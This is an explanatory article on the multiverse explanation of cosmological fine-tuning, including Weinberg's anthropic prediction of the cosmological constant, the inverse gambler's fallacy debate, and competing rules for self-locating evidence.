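# The multiverse explanation of fine-tuning and observation-selection reasoning

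## What is the multiverse explanation of fine-tuning?

The multiverse explanation of fine-tuning is a proposal in cosmology and philosophy about why the universe can support life. Physical theories contain numbers that physicists can measure but cannot derive, such as the masses of particles and the strengths of forces. For some of these numbers, calculations suggest that a slightly different value would have left the universe without stars or chemistry, and presumably without life. This apparent fact is called fine-tuning, a term that does not imply a tuner. According to the multiverse hypothesis, very many universes exist, their constants vary, and a few of them permit life. Living things can only find themselves in one of those few, so on this view they should not be surprised that their universe permits life.

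### What looks fine-tuned, and how sure anyone can be

One standard example of fine-tuning is the speed at which the early universe expanded. Nick Bostrom (2002) explains in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, that if the universe had expanded slightly faster, it would have been a thinning hydrogen gas with no galaxies, and if it had expanded slightly slower, it would have collapsed too soon for life to arise.

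The strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, is another example. Barnes (2021) writes in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* that if this force were a few percent weaker, the nucleus of deuterium (one proton and one neutron) would break apart. Ordinary stars make deuterium in the first step of burning their fuel. Without it, the fuel would ignite only at temperatures and densities too extreme for stable stars to form.

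The most extreme case is the cosmological constant, treated here as the energy density of empty space. Its measured value is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹²³ in Planck units, the natural units of gravity and quantum theory combined. Yet each known quantum field should contribute something like 10⁻⁶⁸, 55 orders of magnitude more, even counting only energies that experiments have thoroughly explored. Some contributions are positive and some negative, and they would have to cancel almost perfectly to give the measured value. Barnes notes that no structure of any kind would form if the total were a few orders of magnitude larger. If it were −10⁻⁶⁸, the universe would collapse about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds after the big bang.

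One reason for caution is that nobody knows what forms life could take under other laws. This somewhat weakens arguments about carbon or deuterium, but it has much less effect on the argument about the cosmological constant, since it is hard to see what could live in a uniform gas or in a universe that lasts a fraction of a nanosecond. Another reason is that a future theory might have fewer free parameters, or none on which life sensitively depends. Bostrom grants this but thinks the record is discouraging. Physicists developed inflation, a theory of very rapid early expansion, largely to remove the kind of tuning in the first example, but inflation seems to require some tuning too.

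Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup argued in 2001 that the probabilities used in fine-tuning arguments are not well defined. Suppose a constant could lie anywhere in a range of width R, and life requires it to lie in a window of width Δ. If every value is equally likely, the chance of a life-permitting value is Δ/R. But if nothing limits the constant, R is infinite. Intervals of equal width must then all have the same probability. If that probability is zero, the total is zero, and if it is positive, the total is infinite, but the total should be one. Any finite window is also infinitely narrow relative to an infinite range, so the constant would seem just as finely tuned if the window were a trillion times wider.

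Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, collects the replies. One can limit the range, since current theories make mathematical sense only up to the Planck scale. One can use a system of probability that admits infinitesimals. Or one can treat the probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, which need not be precise. The limit on the range seems to matter most, because infinitesimals alone do not explain why a narrow window should be more impressive than a wide one. It suits quantities such as masses and energy densities, including the cosmological constant.

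### Chance, design and many universes

If the fine-tuning is real, one response is that there is only one universe and its constants fell in the life-permitting range by chance. Another is design, which Bostrom defines broadly to include any being, principle or mechanism outside the universe that selected its properties or made a life-permitting result probable. The multiverse hypothesis is the main alternative to both. Design and many universes could both be true, but evidence for either would leave less reason to believe the other.

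The multiverse argument runs as follows.

1. Life requires constants within narrow ranges, and a single random setting would almost certainly miss them.
2. Very many universes exist, and their constants differ.
3. So it is probable that at least one universe permits life.
4. A universe that does not permit life contains nobody to observe it.
5. So anyone who observes a universe should expect to observe a life-permitting one, however rare such universes are.

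The explanation requires universes that actually exist and that differ from one another. A merely possible universe has no inhabitants, and listing possibilities does not make it more likely that one that permits life came about. Variation is needed because copies of a lifeless universe would all be lifeless. Physicists have candidate mechanisms for producing such universes. Janssen (2026) explains the leading one in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*: string theory appears to allow an enormous number of values for the constants, and quantum effects can make bubbles with new values form endlessly inside an expanding space. Janssen believes the evidence points this way but says that no experiment has verified string theory or the multiverse.

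Step 4 describes an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Astronomers use the same idea to explain why we live on a planet at the right distance from its star for liquid water. Few planets are, but there are many planets at many distances, and people could only have evolved on a suitable one. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, point out that nobody finds this controversial.

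Without the selection effect, extra universes would explain very little. A bigger cosmos makes it more likely that a given feature appears somewhere but, as Bostrom observes, it also makes it less likely that we are in the place where it appears. Critics doubt that even the selection effect justifies the inference to many universes. They accuse its defenders of the inverse gambler's fallacy, which is inferring from one improbable outcome that there have probably been many trials.

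Most writers compare these hypotheses using Bayesian confirmation theory. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a one in ten chance that a patient's sore throat is bacterial, or odds of 1 to 9. A swab comes back positive for 90% of bacterial infections and 5% of other sore throats. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other, here 90/5, or 18. Multiplying the original odds by this factor gives new odds of 18 to 9, so a positive swab raises the probability of a bacterial infection from 10% to about 67%. If the doctor had started at one in a thousand, the same result would have left the probability below 2%.

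Suppose that a single random universe has a one in a billion chance of permitting life, and that a rival hypothesis makes our observation nearly certain. The Bayes factor in favour of the rival hypothesis is then about a billion. A sceptic can give that hypothesis a prior even lower than one in a billion, or deny that the evidence has those probabilities.

### Does fine-tuning need explaining?

Some people think fine-tuning needs no explanation. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that any complex historical outcome looks absurdly unlikely in advance, but "something has to happen", and people could marvel at whatever did.

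The philosopher Peter van Inwagen called this kind of reasoning "one of the most annoyingly obtuse arguments in the history of philosophy", and answered it with a story. You must draw a straw from a bundle of 1,048,576 straws, all of different lengths. Unless you draw the shortest, someone will kill you before you can learn that you failed. You draw the shortest. Van Inwagen thinks you should conclude that somebody rigged the draw. He thinks it would be silly to reason instead that you had to draw some straw, that each was equally likely, and that you would not be alive to wonder about it if you had drawn any other. In Bayesian terms, if a rigger would reliably give you the shortest straw, drawing it favors rigging over luck by a Bayes factor of about a million. Rigging then becomes more probable than luck for anyone who gave it a prior of more than about one in a million.

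Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson object that we know roughly how life arose from inorganic matter, whereas the straw-drawing story leaves the causes of the draw unknown. If you knew you had drawn the short straw because you drank exactly two pints of Guinness the night before, would you still suspect a benefactor? Bostrom replies that you would not, but only because it is hard to see how anyone could have rigged the draw that way. If each straw lay at the end of its own railway line, you would know exactly how you had reached the short straw and could still suspect whoever put you on the train.

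Their other objection is that you could think about the short straw before you drew it, but nobody could think about life before there was any. This is harder to dismiss. Bostrom changes the story so that nobody can think about the straw beforehand either. In an otherwise lifeless universe, an automaton draws a straw, and a person who has been unconscious since the beginning of time wakes only if it picks the shortest. Bostrom's intuition is that this person should still find the result surprising, though he admits the case is less obvious. Even if he is right, van Inwagen's lottery has a single draw and suggests a benefactor, so it is a better model for design than for many universes.

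What makes one improbable event surprising and another not? A hundred heads in a row is exactly as improbable as any particular jumble of heads and tails, yet only the run of heads makes people suspect the coin. Paul Horwich proposed four conditions. Let E be the event, C the circumstances we had assumed, and K some other view of the circumstances. Then E is surprising when

1. P(E) ≈ 0: the event was very improbable given what we believed;
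2. P(C|E) ≪ P(C): the event makes our assumption much less credible;
3. P(E|K) ≈ 1: the alternative would make the event almost certain;
4. P(K) is small but not too small.

This fits the coin, with C as fairness and K as a bias towards heads, but it does not fit an example from George Schlesinger. He imagined a tornado that touches down in three places and destroys three houses, the only buildings that one man owned. That is surprising even though there is no obvious alternative to chance.

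Bostrom's objection is more serious for the multiverse argument. Let E be the fact that our universe permits life, C chance, and K a suitable multiverse. With the right probabilities, all four conditions hold and E is surprising. But a dull universe containing only one particular pattern of radiation would also be extremely improbable. If we fill in conditions 2 and 3 in the same way, the dull universe is equally surprising, which is absurd. A defender of the argument must therefore explain why the multiverse makes our universe probable and the dull one not. Answering that life is surprising would be circular, since surprise was supposed to follow from the probabilities. The appeal to surprise is also unnecessary, because anyone who could justify the probabilities could put them straight into Bayes' theorem.

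Bostrom thinks a theory with many free parameters is less satisfying than a simple one that fits the same data, and the standard model of particle physics has 25. This is a reason to look for a better theory, but it has little to do with life. A theory with a single constant could still be finely tuned, and life might not depend on any of the constants in a theory with fifty. Any further support for the multiverse has to come from the probability of our evidence given a multiverse, and so from the selection effect.

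Fumagalli reviews the critics and concludes that fine-tuning does call for an explanation other than chance. One of his targets is the objection, which Elliott Sober has pressed, that we were bound to observe life-permitting constants whichever hypothesis is true. Fumagalli answers that the evidence is a discovery, namely how narrow the life-permitting range is, and physicists could have found it to be wide. Another objection is Cory Juhl's: nearly everything, down to a pebble in the back yard, depends on a long list of independent facts, and nobody builds a cosmic argument on pebbles. Here Fumagalli imagines a monkey that types the first canto of Dante's *Inferno*, all 5,020 letters of it. Any other string of that length is just as improbable, but for this one there are plausible explanations that would make it far less so. He adds that intelligent life matters in a way that pebbles do not.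 (John Earman had already made fun of this thought, with a species of mud worms who marvel at how precisely the conductivity of mud suits them.)

These are good replies to the claim that fine-tuning is obviously a brute fact, but they give less support to the multiverse. Fumagalli groups many universes, design and unknown future physics together as "not chance", and declines to choose among them. His argument also relies on the premise that fine-tuning is much more probable on that combined hypothesis than on chance. Bostrom says nobody can get that sort of probability from surprise. In the monkey example, we know about trainers and tampered typewriters, but we have no comparable experience of how universes get their constants.

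### A prediction: the cosmological constant

In one case the reasoning produced a number before anyone had made the measurement. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large the cosmological constant could be without preventing galaxies from forming. Matter thins out as space expands, but the energy density of empty space stays the same. Sooner or later a positive constant dominates, the expansion accelerates, and gravity can no longer pull new clumps together. A region that starts out slightly denser than average has to collapse before then. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg (1997), in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, give the condition as

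δ ≥ (729 ρ_V / 500 ρ̄)^(1/3)

where ρ_V is the energy density of empty space, ρ̄ is the average density of matter when the first atoms formed, and δ is the fraction by which the region exceeded that average. Rearranged, ρ_V can be at most (500/729) ρ̄ δ³ if the region is to become a galaxy. Linde (2002), in *Inflation, Quantum Cosmology and the Anthropic Principle*, has a quicker version. Some galaxies formed when the universe was about a hundred times denser than now, and they could not have done so if empty space had held more than about a hundred times today's density.

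Barnes reports that Weinberg's upper limit on the vacuum energy density was about 550 times the present matter density, or 3 × 10⁻¹²¹ in Planck units. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and the value they inferred is about 1/250 of that limit. The limit is close to the inferred value compared with naive theoretical estimates, which are too high by more than a hundred orders of magnitude.

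But the limit alone does not test the multiverse. Smolin (2004), in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, separates two arguments that people often conflate. The first is that galaxies exist, so the constant cannot be large enough to prevent them, which holds however many universes there are. The multiverse matters only in the second, which adds the assumption that our value should be typical of those that observers see. This assumption is close to what philosophers call self-sampling.

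Martel and colleagues made that second argument precise. The probability of observing a given value is proportional to how often it occurs across universes multiplied by how many observers it allows. They used the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies to represent the number of observers. They also assumed that every value in the relevant range is equally common, because nothing in known physics makes zero special. With an expansion rate close to the modern figure, their model gives an average observed value of roughly five to seven times the present matter density. The measured value is a little over twice that density. Smolin and Linde both report a 5% to 12% chance of a value that low, depending on technical assumptions. Vilenkin (2004), in *Anthropic predictions*, counts this as a success and as proof that such models can pass or fail a test at a stated level of confidence.

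Later calculations have made it look less impressive. Sorini and colleagues modelled star formation over the whole lifetime of universes with constants from zero up to 100,000 times ours. Our value is close to the best for making stars, with about 23% of ordinary matter eventually becoming stars, against a peak of 27%. But that doesn't make our value typical. If all values are equally likely beforehand, a constant between zero and 100 times ours is a hundred times as probable as one between zero and ours. Our value would therefore be average only if star formation fell steeply as the constant increased, and in their model it falls slowly. The median observer would see a constant 539 times ours, and only 0.5% would see one as low as ours.

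Other groups get milder results from the same flat distribution. Sudoh and colleagues (2016), in *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant*, found a 6.7% chance and called the anthropic explanation viable. Sorini and colleagues compare their result with this one and with simulations by Barnes and colleagues (2018) and Oh and colleagues (2022).

| Calculation | What stands in for observers | Median, as a multiple of our value | Chance of a value as low as ours |
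|---|---|---|---|
| Sorini and colleagues | all stars that ever form | 539 | 0.5% |
| Barnes and colleagues | stars formed within 20.7 billion years | 45–59 | 1.9–2.5% |
| Sudoh and colleagues | mass of stars at 15 billion years | 9.1–12 | 6.7–9.7% |
| Oh and colleagues | stars formed in simulations run to about 100 billion years | 8.0 | 12.9% |

The 0.5% figure will probably be revised, because the model doesn't explicitly include the energy that giant black holes pump into galaxies. Sorini and colleagues expect that adding it could suppress late star formation in universes with large constants, which would make our value less unusual. Still, our value is in the low tail in every row.

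The answer also depends on the starting distribution. If the energy scale behind the constant varies evenly, rather than the constant itself, the 0.5% becomes 39%. Sorini and colleagues say they have no good reason to assume this, and that nobody should choose a distribution for the answer it gives. There is also no agreed way to count observers in an infinite multiverse, and so to calculate what fraction of them see a given value. Under two rival counting rules in the 2018 work, the chance of a value as low as ours is 73% or more.

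Sorini and colleagues conclude that there is no multiverse, or that more than the cosmological constant varies across it, or that some basic assumption is wrong. Two recent papers, *Why w ≠ -1?* (2025) and *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (2026), explore the second possibility. Both combine a negative cosmological constant with an axion, a hypothetical field of very light particles, and let the properties of both vary. In the 2026 model, the share of matter in our universe is well within the typical range. However, the 2025 paper assumes that the constant is negative and that observers see an accelerating expansion, and without those assumptions one of its main limits on the axion no longer follows from the basic anthropic argument.

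Even a perfect match between the predicted and observed values of a constant would not settle whether other universes exist. As Sorini and colleagues remark, the probability calculus is the same whether those universes exist or merely could have existed. Weinberg's method gives the values observers should expect to see, given that there are observers. A single universe whose constant was drawn at random, and which happened to permit life, would lead to the same expectation. The two hypotheses differ in how likely it was that there would be any observers at all, so the case for many actual universes depends on whether our own existence counts as evidence for them.

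## Does the argument commit the inverse gambler's fallacy?

Ian Hacking first made this charge in *The inverse gambler's fallacy* (1987), with a story about dice. A gambler enters a room just as somebody is about to roll a pair, and he is invited to bet on whether this is the first roll of the evening or one of many. He asks to see the roll before he bets. It is a double six, and he concludes that there have probably been many rolls already. This is a mistake, because the chance of a double six on this roll is 1 in 36 however many rolls came before it.

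Hacking thought that some multiverse theorists reason in the same way. The physicist John Wheeler had described a universe that expands, collapses and bounces back without end, with new random constants after each bounce. Hacking objected to inferring a long series of earlier universes from the fact that our constants suit life. He did not object to a multiverse he attributed to the physicist Brandon Carter, which contains every possible big-bang universe. If all possible universes exist, then so does ours, and Hacking thought this made the explanation a simple deduction.

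Bostrom suspects that only Hacking draws the line there. If Wheeler's universe bounces infinitely many times, with the same small chance of success each time, then a universe like ours is practically certain to appear. It would be strange if an explanation worked perfectly when the outcome was certain and failed completely when it was almost certain. Still, Hacking's distinction has some merit, because a complete set of possible universes includes this very universe, while a long random series only guarantees one like it.

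In 1988 John Leslie, P. J. McGrath and M. A. B. Whitaker each replied that Hacking had left out the selection effect. Hacking's gambler would have seen the roll whatever it was, but nobody could have seen a lifeless universe. Bostrom suggests a closer comparison, in which the gambler must wait outside until somebody rolls a double six. When he is allowed in, he has reason to think there have been many rolls.

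### White's version

Roger White revived the charge in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes* (2000), and applied it to every kind of multiverse. Suppose a big bang can turn out in n equally likely ways, only one of which permits life. Let α be a name for our universe, which refers to this universe however it might have turned out. White distinguishes two descriptions of the evidence:

- E: α permits life.
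- E′: some universe permits life.

If there are m universes and their constants are independent, each one fails to permit life with probability 1 − 1/n, and they all fail with probability (1 − 1/n)^m. So

P(E′ | m universes) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m

P(E | m universes) = 1/n

The first probability rises with m, and the second stays the same. With two dice, n is 36, and the probability of at least one double six is 0.028 with one roll and 0.94 with a hundred. If you were undecided between one roll and a hundred, learning that a double six had occurred at some point would favour a hundred by a factor of about 34. But the probability that this particular roll is a double six is 0.028 in both cases, so seeing a double six on this roll should not change your mind.

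Although E′ (some universe permits life) follows from E (this universe permits life), White argues that we can't use E′ in place of E. He appeals to the total evidence requirement, the rule that we must judge a hypothesis on everything we know and not on a weaker consequence of it. Hacking had illustrated the danger with a strong swimmer named John, who drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane is raging in the Gulf of Mexico. A hurricane would be an excellent explanation of the weaker fact that John drowned either in Lake Ontario or in the Gulf, but it had nothing to do with his death. White thinks that anyone who argues from E′ makes the same mistake. This is the this-universe objection, which holds that other universes do not make it more likely that this one permits life.

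White also replies to people who feel that a multiverse makes our good fortune less surprising. He argues that a hypothesis can make an event less surprising without being supported by it. Suppose you are standing in the dark, not knowing whether you are alone or in a crowd, when a stray paintball hits you. If you found out that you were in a crowd, you might be less surprised, since the ball was quite likely to hit somebody. But White thinks that being hit gives you no reason to bet on a crowd, because a ball fired at random is no more likely to hit you when other people are around.

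### Two ways to wake Jane

White accepts that we could not have observed a lifeless universe, but he denies that this selection effect helps the argument. He compares two stories about a sleeper named Jane. The first, Case B, comes from McGrath's reply to Hacking, *The inverse gambler's fallacy and cosmology* (1988). Jane goes to sleep while an unknown number of people each roll two dice, and somebody will wake her if any of them gets a double six. She wakes up. The probability of this was 0.028 if there was one player and 0.94 if there were a hundred, so she has good reason to think there were many.

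In Case B*, there may be many sleepers. Each has a partner who rolls two dice once, and each wakes only if their own partner gets a double six. Jane wakes up here too, but her probability of waking was 0.028 however many other sleepers and partners there were, so she has learned nothing about them.

In both stories Jane could not have woken up without a double six, but in Case B any double six would have woken her. White thinks our situation is like Case B*. If another universe had permitted life and ours had not, other people would have existed and we would not. Case B would be the right comparison if we had been disembodied spirits looking for a universe to live in.

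### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom's first reply to White is an argument from symmetry. Let M be the hypothesis that there are many universes. White holds that

P(M | E′) > P(M), but P(M | E) = P(M).

So learning that some universe permits life should raise your confidence in M, and then learning that it is α should lower your confidence again. It follows that learning it was some other universe, β, would have raised your confidence further. Bostrom sees no reason to treat α and β differently. We do live in α, but we could only live there if it permitted life, so our living there is not a further coincidence.

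The following test of the symmetry argument is not taken from Bostrom or White. Suppose that either α is the only universe or there is exactly one other, β. Each possibility has a probability of one half, and each universe has a 1 in 36 chance of permitting life. Learning that some universe permits life raises the probability of two universes to 66%. Learning that α permits life returns it to 50%, but learning that β permits life raises it to 100%, because β exists only if there are two universes. In this case it is clearly right to treat α and β differently.

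The same is true of dice. The roll that Hacking's gambler saw took place whether or not there were others, while a second roll took place only if there were at least two. Bostrom says this gambler is "clearly in error", but the symmetry argument would work just as well in the gambler's defence, so as it stands it proves too much.

However, the test takes the existence of α as given. This is fair in the gambler's case, since he would have seen that roll whatever the result, but we would not have known about α if it had been lifeless. If there was a real chance that α would not exist, and more universes made its existence more likely, then α and β should be treated alike and White's figure for P(E | M) is wrong. The symmetry argument does not settle whether those two conditions hold.

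Bostrom's other replies concern White's claim that universes are like independent rolls of a die. The first is that many cosmological theories imply that universes are not independent. In Lee Smolin's theory, universes produce others inside black holes and pass on some of their properties. In inflationary theories, universes form in a shared background space, so the properties of one can carry information about that space and therefore about the others. This point about physics is fair, but it isn't enough to support the multiverse argument, because the constants of our universe might be evidence about the constants of any other universes without making it more likely that other universes exist.

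Second, Bostrom distinguishes objective chance from rational credence. Two events can be causally unconnected even though learning about one should change what you believe about the other. He imagines three equally likely worlds, each with one big universe and one small one:

| World | Big universe | Small universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | b | e |
| 3 | c | e |

If you learn that the small universe is e, you can rule out the first world, and the probability that the big universe is b or c rises from two thirds to one, even though nothing in the small universe caused anything in the big one. So White can't infer P(M | E) = P(M) from causal independence alone. But the example shows only that causally independent facts can be probabilistically connected. Bostrom still has to explain why the habitability of α should be connected with the number of universes.

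Bostrom also argues that if one universe gives us no information about another, then even E′ should be irrelevant to M, a conclusion White rejects. Bostrom's inference seems wrong, because at least one double six is more likely in a hundred rolls than in one, even though the rolls are independent.

### Could we have lived in another universe?

Darren Bradley thinks Hacking and White have misdiagnosed the fallacy. He argues that what matters is how the evidence came to be observed, not how specific it is. *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* (Bradley 2009) uses an urn that contains one ball if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. A further coin toss for each ball determines whether it is big or small. You then get a small ball from the urn. If it came through a hole too narrow for big balls, the probability of getting a small ball was 1/2 with one ball in the urn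 and 3/4 with two, so the probability that there were two rises from 50% to 60%. If the hole was wide enough for any ball, and one came out at random, the probability was 1/2 either way, so you have learned nothing about the number of balls. On Bradley's view, Hacking's gambler is in the wide-hole case, but we are in the narrow-hole case because we could only have observed a universe that permits life.

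Klaas Landsman suggests several urns instead of one. Each contains a single ball, and you can draw only from the urn assigned to you. The holes are still too narrow for big balls, but drawing a small one is now no evidence of how many other urns there are. In *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015), he says that other universes are relevant only if any universe with the same properties as ours would count as ours. He thinks the multiverse argument depends on this assumption without defending it.

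Saul Kripke argued that a person's origins are essential to them, so you could not have come from a different sperm and egg. One could extend this to universes and say that we could not have existed in a different one, but Bradley finds the extension implausible. Even if you could not have had different parents, he sees no reason why your parents, and theirs, could not have lived in another universe. White answers that a perfect copy of our universe would contain perfect copies of us, who would be other people. Bradley agrees, but says the multiverse argument only needs each additional universe to add some chance that we exist, and does not need every suitable universe to contain us.

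The chance that any given universe contains you could be tiny, say one in a trillion trillion. A million universes would still make your existence about a million times as likely as one universe would. This is a large Bayes factor, even though you would remain extremely unlikely to exist.

Bradley also argues that the multiverse gains support even if we could only have existed in α. He imagines a million people, each paired with one possible roll of the dice. If there is only one roll, only the person paired with it goes to the laboratory to sleep. If there are a million rolls, everyone goes. As in Case B*, each sleeper wakes only if their own roll is a double six. You wake up in the laboratory. Your roll had the same chance of being a double six either way, but you were a million times as likely to be there at all if there were a million rolls. On this view, α is more likely to exist if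 there are many universes, and its existence is the evidence for them.

But both of these arguments depend only on the number of universes, so fine-tuning plays no part in them. They would support a multiverse just as strongly if every possible set of constants permitted life, as White pointed out in a later postscript. By the same reasoning, Bostrom's dull universe of radiation would support M equally well. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, adds that White could say that α's habitability needs explaining, not its existence.

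Philip Goff's *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (2024), the most detailed recent defence of White, begins by repairing the story about Jane. Some people had objected to Goff that she exists before anyone rolls the dice, while we did not exist before our universe. In his version, Jane was conceived through IVF and discovers that her doctor, who was having a nervous breakdown, decided to fertilise the egg only if two dice came up double six. The doctor never did this again. Jane concludes that many other doctors must have been rolling dice over other eggs. This is plainly bad reasoning, and Goff thinks multiverse theorists reason in the same way. But the egg was there before the roll, however many other doctors were rolling dice, so the story still assumes something that Bradley disputes.

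Some philosophers have suggested that a universe's constants are part of what makes it the universe it is. If so, α could not have had different constants. It would exist only if some universe had exactly these constants, which is more likely if there are many universes. Goff mainly argues that this suggestion does not fit the bubble universes of string theory and eternal inflation, which get their constants at random. He thinks the natural view is that our bubble is the region of space it grew from, much as Kripke thought a person's identity depends on the egg and sperm they came from. On that view, the region could have ended up with other constants and no life, and other regions did not affect its chance of getting constants that allow life. Also, if constants alone determined identity, two bubbles in different places with the same constants would be the same universe.

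Juhl (2005), in *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'*, agrees with Hacking that the fallacy exists but denies that arguments for many universes commit it. As Goff describes Juhl's view, more universes would make α more likely to exist even if its constants were accidental. Goff objects that infinitely many universes might have existed, so any finite number of actual ones leaves the probability of α at zero, or 1/∞ as he writes it. This is less persuasive than his account of the bubbles, because eternal inflation may also produce infinitely many actual universes, and then it is unclear what the probability is. His other objection, that such support would have nothing to do with fine-tuning for life, is stronger, but the support could still be real even if "fine-tuning argument" is the wrong name for it.

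### The comparison with planets

If the this-universe objection is sound, it should also apply to planets. Earth would not support life if its mass, chemistry or distance from the sun were very different. Suppose that astronomers had never seen another planet and inferred from Earth's habitability that there were many. Neil Manson and Michael Thrush argued in 2003 that it would be silly to object that other planets don't make this one any more likely to be habitable, and they saw no reason to treat universes differently.

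Friederich is less sure that the objection is silly. Someone could consistently say that Earth was just lucky, and that inferring from its luck that other planets exist would be the inverse gambler's fallacy. He thinks nobody argues about this because we already know from other evidence that there are vast numbers of planets, mostly hostile to life. We no longer need a special law or a designer, whether those planets explain Earth's habitability or only show that planets in general are not built for life.

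He makes the same point about our ancestors. For 500 million years, every one of them survived long enough to reproduce. Natural selection explains why they were well adapted, but not why none of them was unlucky. We could say that we are bound to be descended from the successful animals, or that our ancestors were lucky. Biologists don't need to choose between these answers, since nobody doubts that our ancestors had less fortunate siblings and cousins.

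Friederich suggests that our established standards of rationality may not determine whether the multiverse inference is a fallacy. Independent evidence of other universes would make the question moot, just as evidence of other planets has made the parallel question about planets moot. For example, a collision between our bubble universe and another might have left detectable traces, though he doubts that convincing evidence will be easy to get.

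In *Planetary fine-tuning, cosmological fine-tuning, and the multiverse*, Bradford Saad (2025) imagines someone in ancient times who can't tell whether the existence of many planets would explain why Earth is habitable. We have since discovered both that Earth is finely tuned and that there are many planets. Saad argues that this is a remarkable and misleading coincidence if the planets do not explain the fine-tuning. Saad concludes that we have evidence that this kind of explanation works, which should make us more confident that it works for universes. But we would expect many planets anyway, given how many stars there are and how planets form around them. Finding them is therefore not much of a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that they explain Earth's fine-tuning.

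Saad's other argument starts from the fact that philosophers disagree about whether White is right. In the example, a coin decides whether one person or two will roll a pair of dice. A second coin decides whether you will wake if anyone rolls a double six (Case B) or only if your assigned roller does (Case B*). You wake up. With one roller, the probability of this was 1/36, or about 0.028. With two, it was 0.055 in Case B and 0.028 in Case B*, which average to about 0.041. Waking therefore raises the probability of two rollers from 50% to about 60%, even though you don't know which rule applied. Saad concludes that people who are unsure whether White is right should still treat fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse.

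More extreme numbers make the effect much larger. Suppose that a single universe has a one in a billion chance of permitting life, and that you think there is only a 1% chance that our situation is like Case B. If a multiverse would make a habitable universe almost certain, the Bayes factor in its favour is still about ten million. This should make us suspicious, because a gambler who thought there was a 1% chance that his bad reasoning was sound could use the same method to become confident of a long night of rolls, provided the roll he saw was improbable enough. In Saad's story the second coin affects when you wake up, but it is less clear that doubts about how to reason should enter the calculation in the same way.

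Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, 2022) think that exchanging analogies will not resolve the dispute, because we do not yet understand the problem well enough to tell which analogies are good. They propose a more systematic approach that starts from how people should use self-locating evidence, meaning evidence about who, where or when they are.

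## How much does our own existence support many universes?

Bostrom uses a parable later in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* to explain why the habitability of our universe should have anything to do with how many universes there are. His replies to White had not explained this. In the parable, you are an angel, and nothing physical exists yet. God goes away for a week to create either one universe or many, and you think the two equally likely. A messenger then tells you that universe α exists, but does not say whether there are others. Your conclusion should depend on how the messenger came to report on α.

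In Case 1, the messenger visits whatever God has made and describes a universe he finds there. He was bound to bring news of some universe, so hearing about α gives you no evidence of how many universes exist. In Case 2, the messenger sets out to discover whether α in particular exists, and finds it. This is evidence for many universes, since God was more likely to include α if he made many. Our situation is not like Case 2, because we know about α from living in it, and nobody first picked it from a list of possible universes and then checked whether it was real.

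Case 1 is not quite right either, since that messenger could have reported a lifeless universe. So in Case 3 he looks for a universe that contains observers, and reports α. If you knew that God meant to make at least one inhabited universe (Case 3a), the messenger was sure to find one, so his report should not change your view of how many universes exist. But if God had no such aim, and each universe had only a small chance of containing observers (Case 3b), the report favours many universes, because with only one universe he would probably have had nothing to report.

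Suppose that in Case 3b each universe has a one in a thousand chance of containing observers. With one universe, the messenger has a 0.001 chance of finding observers. With a hundred, he has a chance of about 0.095, so his report favours a hundred universes over one by a factor of about 95. With ten thousand, he is almost certain to find observers, and the factor is almost 1,000. Since the factor cannot exceed 1,000, his report barely favours a million universes over ten thousand.

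This ceiling is the main qualification in Bostrom's conclusion. Our existence favours theories on which there is probably at least one inhabited universe, but it does not favour theories with many inhabited universes over those with a few. More universes make α more likely to exist, but if more of them are inhabited, the messenger is also less likely to pick α, and the two effects cancel. If only α's likelihood of existing mattered, the report would support many universes in Case 3a as well. The dull universe of radiation is no longer a problem, since this messenger would never have reported it.

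Bostrom also argues that the support depends on how good the rival theories are. Fine-tuning suggests that no simple theory predicts our universe without predicting others too. If so, fine-tuning supports a multiverse to the extent that multiverse theories are simpler and more elegant than any single-universe theory that fits the same observations. He adds that fine-tuning itself gives a multiverse further support through the selection effect.

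Another condition is that typical observers in the multiverse should find their universes finely tuned. Suppose life could arise in two ranges of the constants, one broad and one very narrow. Most observers would then live in the broad range, where a small change in the constants would not rule out life. A multiverse like that would not lead us to expect the fine-tuning we see.

White could accept the parable but substitute a different messenger, one ordered to visit α, which God was going to make anyway, and to report back only if it has inhabitants. His report would be equally probable however many other universes there were. The parable doesn't show that our situation is Case 3b rather than this one, so choosing between them requires a more general account of evidence about oneself.

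### Three rules

*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* begins with a problem in White's use of the name α. Suppose every universe has a number stamped on the outside, where its inhabitants can't see it. Roger lives in Universe One and calls his universe α. Universe One had a 1/n chance of permitting life, but Roger doesn't know that α is Universe One, so it doesn't follow that "α permits life" had a probability of 1/n for him. White had already dropped the name in a 2003 postscript and asked instead whether other universes make it more likely that *I* would observe anything.

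Philosophers have no agreed method for answering this question. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell compare three methods. Each starts with the prior probabilities of possible worlds, where a world includes all the universes there are. You multiply each world's probability by a number, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

- **Compartmentalized conditionalization:** multiply by one if anybody in that world has exactly your evidence, and by zero if nobody does.
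- **Self-indication:** multiply by the number of observers in that world who have your evidence.
- **Self-sampling:** multiply by the fraction of all observers in that world who have your evidence.

Suppose three worlds are equally likely. The first contains one person, in a black room, and the second contains one person, in a white room. The third contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out the second world. Under compartmentalized conditionalization, the first and third worlds are now equally probable. Under self-indication, the third is twice as probable as the first. Under self-sampling, the first is more probable, by 3/5 to 2/5, because everyone in the first world sees a black room but only two thirds of the people in the third do.

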